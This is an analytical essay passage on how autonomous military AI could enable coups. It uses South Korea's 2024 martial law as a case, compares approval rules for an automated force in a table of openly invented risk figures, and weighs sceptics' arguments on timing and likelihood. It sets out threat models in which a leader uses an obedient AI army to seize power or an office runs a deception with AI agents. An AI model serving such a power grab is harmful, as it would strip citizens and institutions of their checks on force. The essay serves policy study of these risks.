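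In February 2026 a court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the court viewed the declaration as a plot to "paralyse" the Assembly. His other trials have had mixed results. A seven-year sentence became final in July (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026), and he received his first final acquittal in November (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

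The army's senior commanders sent the troops, and most of what the soldiers did was slow compliance rather than refusal. Civilians rightly resent the same behaviour when an agency uses it against a lawful decision. The Diplomat stresses how vague the orders were, so confusion may have slowed the operation as much as conscience did. Crowds and lawmakers also got in the way. The colonel was in effect a second approver, because he belonged to a different command from the helicopters, and they could not enter the capital's airspace without that command's permission. An automated clearance system would have checked that the flights had the right codes, and if the president's office had supplied them, the helicopters would have arrived 40 minutes earlier.

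### The trade-off

Machines that reliably obeyed national leaders would have stopped the Kwantung Army in 1931, if Tokyo had held firm, but they would also have helped Yoon impose martial law in 2024. The table uses invented numbers to compare three rules about whose approval an autonomous force needs before it moves inside the country. The last two columns give the yearly chance of a successful abuse, first if officers attempt one in 1 per cent of years and leaders in 0.5 per cent, then with those rates reversed.

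| Whose approval the force needs | Officer's attempt succeeds | Leader's attempt succeeds | Yearly risk if officers try more often | Yearly risk if leaders try more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest commander | 50% | 20% | 0.60% | 0.45% |
| The head of government | 5% | 60% | 0.35% | 0.63% |
| The head of government and an independent official | 5% | 20% | 0.15% | 0.23% |

With these figures, moving control from commanders to the head of government lowers the total risk where officers are the likelier offenders and raises it where leaders are. The two rules carry equal risk when leaders attempt misuse about 1.1 times as often as officers. Requiring two approvals gives the lowest risk in both columns, but only because the table assumes that the official is truly independent and that delay does no harm. If the leader can dismiss the official at will, the risks in the third row become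 the same as those in the second.

So the relative frequency of the two kinds of attempt matters a great deal, but it is uncertain. Powell and Thyne left far fewer self-coups out of their list than the number of coups they kept, but they were not looking for self-coups, and most of the coups happened in poor countries. The balance looks different in rich democracies. South Korea's generals last seized power in 1979 and 1980, before the country was a democracy, and an elected president made the 2024 attempt. One case can't establish a rate, but the armed forces of rich democracies have hardly attempted a coup in fifty years, so it would be odd for one of these countries to give its leader sole control of an automated army for fear of its generals. That choice would be much easier to defend in a country like Niger, where the elected president's own guard removed him from power.

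The comparison depends on how much harm each kind of abuse does, as well as how often it happens. A rogue office may deceive ministers for years, but the government can close it once somebody finds out. A leader who has used an automated army to stay in power is harder to stop, because the leader controls the people who would have to act. That is a reason to accept a somewhat higher risk of small breaches in exchange for a lower risk of a self-coup, for example by leaving some physical tasks to people who can refuse orders.

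Leaders can also use fear of military disobedience as an excuse to abuse their own power. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the armed forces and public service, arrested opponents and closed news organisations, De Bruin told Duck of Minerva. A leader who wanted military AI to obey only him could describe this as protection against disloyal officers, and might believe it.

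### Is any of this likely?

Sceptics can point out that coups in rich democracies are almost unknown, and only partly because they are difficult. Most officers there don't want to rule, and they know that almost nobody would accept them as rulers. AI changes what a plotter can do much more than what officers want. Past coups all needed soldiers, so the record is limited evidence about a coup without them, but this doesn't make one likely. The rarity of coups is less reassuring about abuse by leaders, who already hold office and have supporters. It is not reassuring at all about small unauthorised operations, which rich democracies have had repeatedly.

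Another doubt is about timing. Jon Lindsay jokes that war at machine speed is always ten years away, and this applies even better to robot armies. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade, citing trends in AI development. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5 times a year, better algorithms were tripling what developers got from it each year, and improvements after training added roughly another factor of three. Their combined effect was equivalent to increasing computing power more than thirtyfold each year.

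METR's measurements of AI agents since then have supported them, at least for work done on computers. The measurements provide much less evidence about whether machines could refuel aircraft or guard a parliament. A robot coup therefore still looks a long way off, but an office may soon be able to run a deception with three people and a set of AI agents.

Sceptics may also expect institutions to adapt, as they did to aircraft and computers, because armies test new weapons and legislators eventually write rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that faster technology doesn't speed up the people and procedures that have to respond to it. They calculate that if everything in the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Progress may not be as fast as they foresee, but a weaker version of the argument holds even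 without an intelligence explosion, because parliaments pass defence laws once a year and an agency can replace the model its staff use in an afternoon.

Finally, a government can use AI to catch plotters by comparing records or flagging unusual orders, so better AI does not necessarily favour them. This is probably the sceptics' best argument about rogue units, since ministers usually have more money and computing power than any colonel. But it does nothing to reduce the danger from leaders, because a system that can find disloyal officers can also find those who stall a leader's abusive orders.
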